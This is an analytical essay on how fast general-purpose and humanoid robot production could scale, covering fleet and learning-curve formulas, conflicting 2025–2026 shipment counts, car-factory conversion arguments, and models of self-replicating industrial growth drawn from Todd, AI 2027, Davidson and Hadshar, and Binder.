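# The cost and scale-up limits of general-purpose robot fleets

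## What a forecast of robot numbers has to estimate

A general-purpose robot can switch between many different manual tasks without anyone rebuilding it. Few robots at work today can do this. According to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, the machines in Chinese factories mostly stay in one place and serve a single purpose, such as assembly, inspection or sorting. The main current example of a general-purpose robot is the humanoid, which has a torso, arms and human-like senses and moves on legs or wheels. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that keeps the industry's statistics, defines a humanoid in its *Humanoid Robot Survey* as able to do tasks "in an environment designed for humans without the need to adapt it". Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, judge that most humanoids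 cannot yet do much useful work.

If robots became able to do general physical work, the work of billions of people would become a market for them, and the question would be how fast factories could build robots. Some writers expect production to reach a billion robots a year within about five years, while others expect that to take several decades. The rate of production would affect how quickly economies grew once machines could do physical as well as mental work. It would also affect the risk of AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, because such systems would need people or machines to run the power plants, mines and chip factories.

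A forecast of robot numbers depends on how many robots makers produce now, how fast that production doubles, how long a robot lasts, and how fast its cost falls.

### Annual production and the fleet

Annual production is the number of robots manufacturers make in a year, and the fleet is the number of working robots at a given time. For 2025, IFR (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots at work in factories and a little over 600,000 new installations, so the fleet was about eight times the number installed that year.

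When production grows at a steady rate, a short formula links the two. Call P the current rate of production in robots per year, T the doubling time of production, and L the life of a robot, both in years. Factories s years ago were running at P × 2^(−s/T). Add up everything they made over the last L years, leave out anything older because it has worn out, and the fleet S is

S = P × (T / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−L/T))

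Here ln 2 is about 0.693, P × (T / ln 2) is the number of robots ever made, and the last bracket is the share of them that still work. If P = 10 million, T = 1 year and L = 3 years, factories have made about 14.4 million robots, seven eighths of them still work, and the fleet is about 12.6 million.

If production had stayed at 10 million a year, the same three-year life would give a fleet of 30 million. Fast growth keeps the fleet small relative to production, because three years earlier the factories were making only an eighth as many robots. It also makes durability matter less. Extending a robot's life from three years to ten increases the fleet only from 12.6 to 14.4 million if production doubles every year, but from 27 to 72 million if it doubles every ten years.

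P is the production rate at a given moment, which is easy to confuse with output over a year. If production doubles every year, factories running at 10 million robots a year have made only 7.2 million in the preceding twelve months. A forecast that production will reach 10 million a year by the end of 2030 is therefore considerably weaker than a forecast that 10 million robots will be made during 2030.

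The formula can also be used to estimate a robot's working life from the fleet size, annual installations and growth rate. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of robotic arms has been doubling about every eight years. With IFR's figures of 5 million robots and 600,000 installations, this gives a working life of 14 or 15 years. The estimate is rough because growth in industrial robots has come in waves. Humanoids have no comparable record, because most of those in existence were built in 2026, and the three-year life in the example above is only an assumption.

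### How cost falls as production grows

The usual model for cost is the experience curve, also called Wright's law: unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In symbols,

C = C0 × (Q / Q0)^(−b)

where Q is the number of units ever made, C is the cost of a unit at that point, C0 and Q0 are the cost and cumulative production at the start, and b sets the steepness. Each doubling of Q multiplies cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, which is the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

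A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an exponent b of about 0.32. Three doublings of cumulative production reduce cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51% of its starting level, so cost halves in slightly more than three doublings. At a learning rate of 50%, b is 1 and cost halves with each doubling.

Small differences in the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, compound into very large differences in forecast cost. The average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). If we take that price as the cost and cumulative production doubles ten times, about a thousandfold increase, a 20% learning rate lowers the cost to about $3,200. A 50% rate lowers it to about $29, which is less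 than the metal would cost. A 50% rate therefore can't hold for ten doublings, and a forecaster who uses one has to say where it stops.

Cumulative production Q counts every robot ever made, including scrapped ones, so it differs from both annual production and the size of the fleet. If production grows at a steady rate, Q doubles in the same time as annual production. With a 20% learning rate, cost halves about every three years if production doubles every year, but takes more than nine years to halve if production doubles every three years. Production also depends on cost, because cheaper robots attract more buyers and more buyers justify more factories. This makes it hard to forecast cost and production separately.

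### What is inside a humanoid

In *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), the consultancy Roland Berger sorts a humanoid's parts into groups that include actuators, hands, perception, computing, energy and structure. An actuator moves a joint and consists of a motor, usually with gearing or a screw, plus sensors and control electronics. Most robot motors contain neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) permanent magnets. The motors spin fast but with little turning force, so a reducer, which is a precision gearbox, trades speed for force to let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière put the usual number of reducers at 20 to 40 per humanoid. Designers tend to use planetary gearboxes in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, cycloidal ones in the elbows, and very compact strain wave gears in the wrists and fingers. Where a joint needs a straight push, a screw converts the motor's rotation into linear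 motion. Encoders measure each joint's angle, and torque sensors measure the turning force on it. Cameras track the surroundings, and small motion sensors track the robot's balance. A battery powers these parts and an onboard computer coordinates them.

The parts a robot needs depend on its design. A quasi-direct drive joint has a larger motor and little gearing, so it needs fewer precision gears and more magnet material. Hands vary even more. Denain and Rivière report roughly 50 actuators in each hand of Tesla's current Optimus robot, and they estimate that if much of the industry adopted similar hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. A plain two-fingered gripper needs hardly any reducers. Forecasters therefore have to decide what kind of hand the robots will have before they can estimate how many robots a given supply of gears could support.

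### How many humanoids makers ship now

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 are fairly close. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers produced about 16,000, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same number for robots installed. Omdia, another research firm, counted a little over 13,000 shipped, according to Fortune (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) includes a figure from the state news agency Xinhua of 14,400 Chinese shipments, about eight in ten of the world's, which implies about 18,000 worldwide.

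Counterpoint has since recorded a steep rise in humanoid shipments, with over 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). Its counts for 2025 and 2026 total roughly 54,000 robots, about 1% of the number of industrial robots in use.

Other counts for 2026 differ widely. For the first half of the year, the market-research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide (TechNode, 2026), Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000. Chinese industry bodies reported higher figures. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, 2026). A report from the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 gave China more than 40,000, which it claimed was 97% of the world total (Tao and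 Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

Splitting the totals by company explains part of the difference. The three research firms roughly agree that the two biggest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped between 13,600 and 16,700 robots combined. They disagree about the remaining makers, for which Smart Analytics Global's total leaves fewer than 5,000 robots and IDC's leaves more than 11,000. China has over 140 humanoid manufacturers, most of them small, and a foreign analyst can easily miss some. Even so, the 40,000 figure would require the smaller firms to have shipped around 25,000 robots in six months, about five times what Smart Analytics Global or Counterpoint found.

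Different definitions probably account for much of the remaining difference, though this is an inference. IFR counts wheeled as well as legged humanoids, and it asks makers to report robots under and over 140 cm separately. IDC's breakdown of the 2025 market, as described by IT Brief Australia, includes wheeled humanoids as a separate category. A count that includes every wheeled robot with a torso and arms, or every knee-high classroom model, will be much larger than one limited to adult-sized walking robots.

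Organisations that count robots also differ in which event they count. IFR prefers installations, when a robot starts productive work at the customer's site, and takes shipments as second best. In a forecast carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), the bank Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers, leaving out prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that makers use themselves. Many humanoids now generate training data, some plausibly for the firm that built them, and one organisation may count such a robot as a shipment while another leaves it out. It may also matter that the two highest figures come from organisations with an interest in showing a large Chinese industry.

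Counterpoint's series is a reasonable baseline because it falls between the extremes and roughly matches AgiBot's own total. AgiBot shipped over 5,000 humanoids in 2025 by Omdia's count and 9,700 in the first half of 2026 by Counterpoint's. Its 28.8% share of third-quarter shipments, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), adds about 4,600. The sum is a little over 19,000, close to the cumulative 20,000 the company announced as of September. The match is weaker evidence if Counterpoint relies on AgiBot's own reports, which seems likely.

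Estimates also disagree about what the robots are used for. Smart Analytics Global puts over 70% of shipments in industrial and commercial use. Counterpoint puts over 60% in entertainment, research and the production of training data, with 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses and logistics. IDC's estimate is close to Counterpoint's. A robot hired to dance in a shopping centre may count as "commercial" in one scheme and "entertainment" in the other. Counterpoint's split is more useful for forecasting, because demand for robots as performers and research subjects does little to predict demand for them as workers. Denain and Rivière call the present growth of humanoids "probably anomalous" for much the same reason.

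### How many doublings remain

Sixteen thousand robots a quarter is 64,000 a year. Ten million a year is about 156 times as many, which takes a little over seven doublings. A billion a year is over 15,000 times as many, which takes about fourteen doublings.

| Annual production to reach | Doublings from 64,000 a year | Time if production doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 36 months |
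|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7.3 | 3.6 years | 7.3 years | 22 years |
| 1 billion | 13.9 | 7.0 years | 14 years | 42 years |

Each of these doubling times has some basis. Six months is Denain and Rivière's estimate for humanoids from 2022 to 2025. Counterpoint's August forecast for 2026 is a little over three times the 2025 figure, which implies doubling in about seven months. Thirty-six months is roughly the average that Denain and Rivière find across all kinds of robot, including drones and robot vacuum cleaners. Twelve months is near their figure of ten for four-legged robots, whose growth they consider a more reliable guide because the market is larger and buyers mostly want them for inspection and security work. Commercial forecasters expect growth a little slower than that. Smart Analytics Global projected 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, which means doubling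 about every 16 months. Forecasters have also been revising their numbers upward. IDC (2026) raised its 2030 forecast from 510,000 in April to 750,000 by the end of September.

The disagreement over the 2026 count has little effect on the forecast. The gap between 19,100 and 40,000 is about one doubling, which takes six months on the fastest path in the table. The choice of doubling time, however, moves the date for producing a billion robots a year by 35 years. Reaching that rate within five years of today would require annual production to double every 4.3 months without a break, which is faster than humanoid production has grown even from a base of a few thousand.

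No real industry keeps the same doubling time for fourteen doublings. Growth could speed up after a demand shock, a sudden large rise in demand such as would follow if robots became able to do most manual work. It will slow when production meets a binding constraint, the input that runs out first and so limits output. The growth path also affects the size of the fleet. If robots last three years and production has just reached 10 million a year, the fleet is about 7 million if production doubled every six months, but nearly 22 million if it doubled every three years.

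## The case for a billion robots a year from converted car factories

A billion robots a year is about fourteen doublings above today's production. Robot makers could skip most of those doublings if they took over existing factories. In the Second World War, car makers switched to planes and tanks within a few years, and some forecasters expect a similar switch to robots. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated what robots would cost, how much demand there would be, and how many industry could make. He assumed that robots had become good enough to replace people in many physical jobs.

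### The cost of making a robot

Todd started from a humanoid that cost about $100,000, at a time when makers built perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumed the cost would fall 20% with each doubling of production, about the rate for solar power and a reasonable middle value among estimates for other industries, which run from 5% to 40%. A thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would then cut the cost of a robot to about 11% of the original, or roughly $10,000, which is about what it costs to manufacture a car.

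He then reasoned that a humanoid, which contains about a tenth as much material as a car, might eventually cost a tenth as much, or $1,000. He doubled that to $2,000 because the parts for fine movement might stay hard to make.

At the two ends of Todd's own range of learning rates, ten doublings take the cost to about $60,000 (5%) or $600 (40%).

He also applied the learning rate to annual production, although the experience curve runs on cumulative production. This makes little difference, even if growth speeds up sharply and cumulative production lags behind. Suppose humanoid production had been doubling every six months and then began to double every 3.6 months, the pace needed to go from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years. By the time factories were making 10 million a year, cumulative production would have risen about 600-fold, and a robot would cost about $13,000 instead of the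 $11,000 calculated from annual production.

Ten doublings reach only 10 million robots a year, however, a hundredth of the billion Todd goes on to discuss. If the same cost curve continued to that level, a robot would cost about $2,500, close to the $2,000 he got from comparing materials. The two arguments are better treated as two estimates of the same cost, since multiplying the two cost reductions would count some of the savings twice.

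The $100,000 starting price is also out of date, since the average humanoid now sells for under $30,000. But a robot with hands good enough to replace a worker may well cost more, so $100,000 is still defensible.

### The cost of an hour's work

Todd assumed a robot lasts three years and works around the clock, which comes to about 26,000 hours. He allowed a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which doubles the hardware bill over three years. Tesla's Optimus draws about 0.3 kilowatts, so electricity at $0.10 a kilowatt-hour adds three cents an hour.

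Computing is the largest cost at first. A person can take in or produce about 300 tokens of text a minute (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes). Todd multiplied this by ten to allow for video and cross-checking, which gives 180,000 tokens an hour. That cost about $10 at the price of o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model. He expected algorithms to become about three times more efficient each year, which would cut the $10 to about a cent after six years.

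| Cost per hour | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Computing, after six years | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | $0.80 | $0.20 |

Todd concluded that a robot would cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a worker in a rich country.

That conclusion would change little even if several of these inputs were badly wrong. Without learning-curve savings, a $100,000 robot would cost about $7.60 an hour for hardware, maintenance and electricity, still less than most employers in rich countries pay for physical work. In the comments on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, the forum version of his post, a reader argued that machines running day and night need far more repair than cars do, and Todd accepted that his hardware cost estimate could be off by a factor of two.

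The assumption of round-the-clock work matters more. On a 40-hour week, the hardware costs about $1.60 an hour for a $10,000 robot and $16 for a $100,000 robot. Cheap robots would still cost less than human workers on a single shift, but expensive ones might do so only in places that run all night.

### Demand, and what car plants could supply

Billions of people do physical jobs, and Todd thought demand could quickly reach about a billion robots a year. If production stayed at that rate and robots lasted three years, the fleet would level off at three billion. He could also imagine several robots per person, mostly in mining, construction and factories, which might require producing 10 billion a year.

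He cautioned that clumsy robots would sell in smaller numbers, although warehouses could use robots that lack human dexterity. He also said that institutions in some areas might insist that robots outperform people, as they do with the safety of self-driving cars, and that a public backlash could keep robots out of many jobs.

Todd estimated supply by comparing the weights of cars and robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, that is 135 billion kg, enough for 1.7 billion robots of 80 kg. Todd assumed that conversion would be 50% efficient, which leaves about 840 million robots a year, and he rounded this to a billion. He thought the industry might reach that rate in under five years.

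If hundreds of car plants retooled at once, they would make few robots for a year or more, and then production would jump as the new lines started. This differs from the steady doublings of a young industry, so the doubling times of today's humanoid makers are of little use for predicting it. The pace would depend on how long a plant takes to retool and whether its suppliers can keep up. Even building a new plant takes only six to twelve months in China, though two years or more in most Western countries, according to Denain and Rivière, so construction time alone does not rule out a five-year timeline.

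Todd expected a much slower rise if car plants could not or did not convert. Tesla often more than doubled its car production in a single year, and at one doubling a year it takes 17 years to go from 10,000 robots to a billion. He gave 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained, as a lower bound on growth. At that rate the same increase takes about 44 years.

These figures assume no help from AI or the robots themselves. Todd guessed that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, could make the expansion two to ten times faster than historical rates. That would shorten the 17 years to roughly two to nine.

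### Superintelligent managers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, relies much more on this speed-up. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he wrote with Lifland and colleagues, describes AI systems that outdo the best humans at almost every mental task by early 2028 and then direct a wartime-style conversion of industry.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI developers race ahead, the United States and China set up special economic zones with little red tape, and factories there are producing a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. In the other, the developers slow down for a few months to make their systems safe, and the leading AI company then starts buying car plants. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so in this ending a tenth of the country's car factories make perhaps 100,000 robots a month. Production of all the new kinds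 of robot is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028.

The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year, about an eightieth of Todd's billion. The scenario also has a converted plant making one robot for each car it used to make, whereas Todd's figures imply nine or more. At one robot per car, converting every car plant in the world would yield 90 million robots a year. Many of the scenario's robots are not general-purpose, since the total includes autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment. The scenario relies on later growth to reach larger numbers. It projects that the new economy would double in about a year if it were cut off from the old one, and faster if the two traded.

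In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said he expects car factories to convert to making robots because cars and robots probably use similar components and materials. He said a very rich company with superintelligent AI would buy the factories or partner with their owners. It would want mining robots, construction robots and machine tools as well as humanoids, because these would help it build more factories. Human workers would do the early building, and AI systems watching through the workers' phones would tell them where to put each part.

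Kokotajlo guessed that converting the factories would go about five times faster than mobilisation in the Second World War. He told 80,000 Hours that the best industrial managers are far better than good ones, which suggests that nobody is near the limit of the skill. His example was Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has moved several times faster than its rivals. If Musk is twice as fast as other leading industrialists, Kokotajlo reasoned, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. He thought his guess already accounted for regulation and other ordinary delays, because wartime planners faced them too. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that no historical conversion of assembly lines has gone this fast, and they say they are very uncertain.

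Managers control only part of the time a conversion takes, which is the weak point in this reasoning. If decisions, planning and coordination account for half of that time, eliminating them entirely would only double the pace. For a fivefold speed-up, better management would have to remove at least 80% of the time, and machine-tool deliveries, installation and testing would have to fit into the rest. SpaceX shows that a well-run company can far outpace slow ones, but it is weaker evidence about how much faster an already urgent wartime programme could have gone.

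The forecast depends almost entirely on the fivefold speedup. One reader of *Once robots can do physical jobs* estimated that American combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. If robot production started at 10,000 a year, grew tenfold a year for two years and then doubled annually, it would reach a billion a year after about twelve years, or in less than two and a half years if everything went five times faster. The aircraft record may understate what industry could do, since the need for bombers stopped growing once the war was being won. Kokotajlo's other example, Ukraine's drone production, grew faster, from what he guessed was a few hundred to several million a year, but a small drone is far simpler than a humanoid.

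### Why weight is a poor measure of capacity

Todd estimates supply by treating a kilogram of car as interchangeable with a kilogram of robot. But much of a car's weight is in its body, wheels, seats and glass, and the presses and paint shops that handle car bodies would be of little use in a robot plant. An 80 kg humanoid has many small, precise joints. At 20 to 40 reducers (gearboxes) each, a billion humanoids a year would need 20 to 40 billion reducers, at least 220 for every car now made.

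Some readers of Todd's post thought the gap was manageable. One pointed out that cars and robots share batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, that Tesla makes both, and that robots don't need the giant casting presses some car makers use. Others thought humanoids needed much more processing per kilogram, and Todd agreed he should have included a factor of two for this. He also accepted that some plants would keep making cars, but noted that converting half would still give half a billion robots. Together, the two corrections reduce his 840 million to about 210 million a year.

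A reader of Todd's original post objected that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants such as Volkswagen's in Wolfsburg are surrounded by suppliers, who depend on other suppliers, and a shortage at any of them can stop the line. Robots would also need finer tolerances than cars, and makers would have to calibrate each robot's whole body. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. The objection about suppliers seems essentially right to me, because Todd's 135 billion kg is the weight of finished cars, including the suppliers' parts. Converting that capacity means converting thousands of firms, many of which make parts that robots don't need.

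None of these readers offered production data, and Todd asked people who knew manufacturing to correct him. He also repeated a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had looked into several minerals people had proposed as limits and found none that changed his view, though he could not recall which minerals he had checked. A billion robots a year would also need very large amounts of rare-earth magnets.

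### Robots that can already do the work

Both forecasts start from the point when robots can do the jobs. When Todd wrote, he thought they barely had the dexterity of a toddler. Some evidence suggests that software is the main thing missing. A reader of the forum post described a robot that students built from about $30,000 of parts. With a person controlling it remotely, it made coffee, emptied a dishwasher and folded laundry. Similar hardware might be enough for some housework if an AI could control it, but a demonstration doesn't show that the machine would last three years in a factory.

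Even if good software arrives first, mass production may come many years after a working design. The journalist Timothy Lee, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the necessary abilities and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Kokotajlo expects the whole process to be faster. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he still argued in July 2026 that superintelligence was probably only a few years away. If it arrived in 2029 and Todd's five years began then, production would reach a billion robots a year in about 2034.

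Car makers could shorten that wait by converting early. Todd expected initial profit margins of 90 to 99%, and if an hour of a robot's work is worth $20, the robot does more than $500,000 of work in three years. But a company that retools before the design has settled may have to retool again, and it loses the income from its cars in the meantime.

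## The case for robots that build more robots

Converted car plants can make only as many robots as existing industrial capacity allows. Further growth requires building new factories, which need workers as well as machines. If robots could do that work, they could staff the factories that make more robots, and output could keep growing long after the last car plant had been converted. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen and how fast. They use "industrial explosion" to mean very fast growth of physical output once automated factories can build more automated factories.

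### From AI-directed workers to automated factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master office work before manual work, because there is far more data on office work and software avoids the friction of the physical world. For a while, AI would be plentiful but capable robots would be scarce, and the quickest way to raise output would be for AI to direct human workers through their phones, as Kokotajlo also expects. AI would also improve factory processes and coordinate large projects.

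They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good direction might double output per worker. Top firms are about three times as productive as average firms, so better organisation might triple it. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could take up manual work, which might double the workforce. Multiplying the three gains gives 12, which they round down.

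Tenfold is probably too high. The gains overlap, since top firms do well partly because they hire better workers. Top firms also own better equipment, and advice from an AI does little for old equipment. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so former office workers could not quickly double the manual workforce. Another critic, David Manheim, thought the estimate might be too low, because the best workers may be many times better than average. Todd replied that, in the studies he had seen, such extreme differences appear mainly in elite knowledge work.

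Whatever its size, this gain comes only once, because people can work only so efficiently. Growth after that would depend on robots. Davidson and Hadshar describe many factories whose different machines make parts for one another and together reproduce the whole system, rather than a single robot that copies itself. Many of the early machines might be humanoids, because most equipment today is designed for human bodies, and more specialised designs would follow.

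Eventually engineers would turn to much smaller machines, which are faster to build. Bacteria can double in hours, fruit-fly populations in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time. When a reader objected that a superintelligence might beat evolution, Davidson agreed that the figure was not a true limit but added that fruit flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. Nobody has designed machines like these, so forecasts of general-purpose robots depend on how fast ordinary factories could reproduce.

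### How long the first doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the fleet's first doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI to control it.

In 2022 US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value. By one estimate, if all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would match their existing stock in about two years (5.4 / 2.6). This overstates the time because the new factories would start producing before then. With continuous reinvestment and no wear, the stock would double in about 1.4 years.

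They then adjust the two-year doubling time for several things they left out. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth. They expect the cost of the robots to matter less than the gain from running factories day and night. Finally, they guess that superhumanly capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Like Kokotajlo's fivefold speed-up of factory conversion, this is a guess about management, and without it the estimate stays close to two years.

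They also estimate how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts and was twice as productive as the average person would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They explain that this is too fast because the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory. A robot maker today might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the fleet has to double every year, the new factory has to pay for itself in one year, so the factory cost per robot rises tenfold.

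The size of this correction depends on how much of the price is factory cost. If factory cost is $20,000 of the $100,000 and the doubling time is T years, each robot costs $80,000 + $200,000/T and earns $240,000 × T, so it breaks even when T is about 1.1 years. If the whole $100,000 were factory cost, it would break even when T is about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of one to two years, partly because doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks, at enormous expense. They then halve the figure, assuming that half the cost of making a robot is human thinking that AI could do almost for free. This again gives about a year or less. They rightly put less weight on this method than on the manufacturing data. The $240,000 is what a robot could earn while workers are scarce, and wages would fall as robots multiplied. It is good evidence that investors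 would want to build robots quickly, but it is little help in judging whether steelworks and power stations could keep up.

The note's appendix gives a more cautious estimate than its main text, with an initial doubling time of a few years rather than months or decades. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Both calculations assume that people reinvest everything the robots make. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson acknowledged that people now consume 80% of output and reinvest 20%, and that at this rate doublings would take five times as long.

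### How falling costs would speed up later doublings

Robots would become cheaper as factories gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if the cost of a robot halves, the same effort produces twice as many robots and the fleet's growth rate doubles. They found no reliable record of robot costs, so they used learning rates from other industries and concluded that the fleet would double one to five times for each doubling of its growth rate.

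Suppose the first doubling takes a year and cost halves with every three doublings. Each doubling then takes 79% as long as the one before, so the first three last 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months. Ten doublings take 4.4 years instead of ten years. They take 5.8 years if cost halves every five doublings, and two years if it halves every time. No real industry could keep this up for long, because at three doublings per halving, an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than five years.

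Energy might slow the growth of robot production. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* noted that a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its successor. Another answered that panels now take around a year to return the energy used to make them, but that this is not a physical limit, since some living plants double in a day or two. Davidson and Hadshar themselves warn that factories, machine tools or infrastructure might get cheaper more slowly than robots and hold back the whole system. Checking this requires following every industry that supplies a robot factory, including steel, cement and electricity.

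### Why the number of workers limits growth today

One contributor to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that doubling every input to production should double output, because firms could copy what they already do. Firms can copy machines and buildings, but not workers.

In an imaginary economy with 100 machines and 100 workers, each machine needs one worker. A machine in the steelworks makes 8 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in the workshop builds two new machines a year, using 4 tonnes of steel for each. One machine in the steelworks therefore supplies one in the workshop, and the pair builds two machines a year, or one for each machine in use.

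If a tenth of the economy's 100 machines wear out each year, it needs ten machines to make replacements, five in each sector. The other 90 make consumer goods. Nobody builds extra machines because there would be no one to run them, so output stays flat however productive the workshop is.

Suppose engineers design a robot that can do a worker's job and takes half as much steel and machine time to build as a machine. A new machine with its own robot would then take as much to build as 1.5 machines. If everyone stopped making consumer goods, 100 machines could build about 67 robot-run machines a year. With a tenth of existing machines wearing out each year, the total would grow 57% a year and double roughly every year and a half.

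People would not give up all consumer goods, so suppose they cut the number of machines making them from 90 to 80 and keep it there. At first this leaves only 20 machines to build other machines, and half of those build replacements, so the economy adds about seven machines in the first year. It reaches 200 machines after five years and 400 after a little over seven, and its doubling time keeps falling toward a year and a half.

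### What US industry data imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did the equivalent calculation for the United States in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used input-output analysis, which tracks what each industry buys from every other. The US government surveys businesses every five years to compile this data, and the most recent full tables, for 2017, cover 402 industries. Other tables list the machines and buildings that each industry uses.

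The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of such an economy. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a textbook chapter, sets up the general problem with one table of the goods each activity uses and another of the goods it produces. Binder's version appears in a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). With household consumption and exports set to zero, it amounts to

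x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. A holds the materials and services each industry uses up per dollar of output, D holds the spending needed to replace worn-out capital, and B holds the capital needed per dollar of annual output. Only one mix of industries can sustain the highest possible g, just as the imaginary economy grows fastest when its investment machines split evenly between steel and machine-building. The doubling time is 0.693 / g.

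To replace workers, Binder added a robot industry and a computing industry. He assumed that a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four people because it works around the clock, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre does the thinking of 130 people. The next table gives the doubling time of physical output, in years, for different levels of factory use.

| How factories run | Free robots and computing | Binder's central costs | Ten times those costs |
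|---|---|---|---|
| As they do today | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Day and night, with normal maintenance | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the year | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Robots account for only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix, and data centres for 0.5%. Construction rises from about 5% of the economy to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robots' small share weakens the argument that falling robot costs would speed up growth. Even free robots and computing would shorten the doubling time by only about a month. For growth to accelerate as Davidson and Hadshar describe, steelworks, buildings and power stations would have to get cheaper too.

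Construction delays matter more. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder explains them with an economy that has a single industry. Without delays it grows at a rate a. If new capital takes τ years to come into use, growth falls to the value of g that solves

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a at 0.8 a year and no delay, output doubles in about ten months. A six-month delay lowers the growth rate g to about 0.59. A one-year delay lowers it to 0.49, at which output doubles every 17 months. Long delays slow growth a lot but do not stop it. When Binder adds average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and more expensive mining and energy, the US economy doubles in 1.2 years if factories run day and night, or 1.5 years if they run at today's pace.

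Binder also allowed for consumption, and estimated that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. This is about twice the doubling time for factories that run day and night without construction delays, so his estimate seems to leave out those delays. When the technical series combines the delays, more expensive mining and energy, and a conventional model of how much people choose to save, the doubling time is 2.2 years.

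Binder ran a coarser version for 18 rich countries and found similar growth rates, so using American data seems to make little difference. He lacked reliable data for China, but expected it to grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less capital. For the same reason, older American methods would allow faster growth than current ones. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers but less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage once robots make labour cheap. Binder estimates that the economy could double in four to eight months if it used old methods, removed offices and other facilities that exist only for people, and built cheaper, less durable equipment. He considers some of these savings, especially those from less durable equipment, much less certain than others.

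### Why growth would start slowly

Those speeds are for an economy that already has the best mix of industries. The real US economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, and it has hardly any general-purpose robots. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculated the fastest way to get from today's mix to the best one without anyone's consumption falling.

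A formula gives the rough size of the delay. Imagine that investors divert a share i of national output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. If the economy needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/i)

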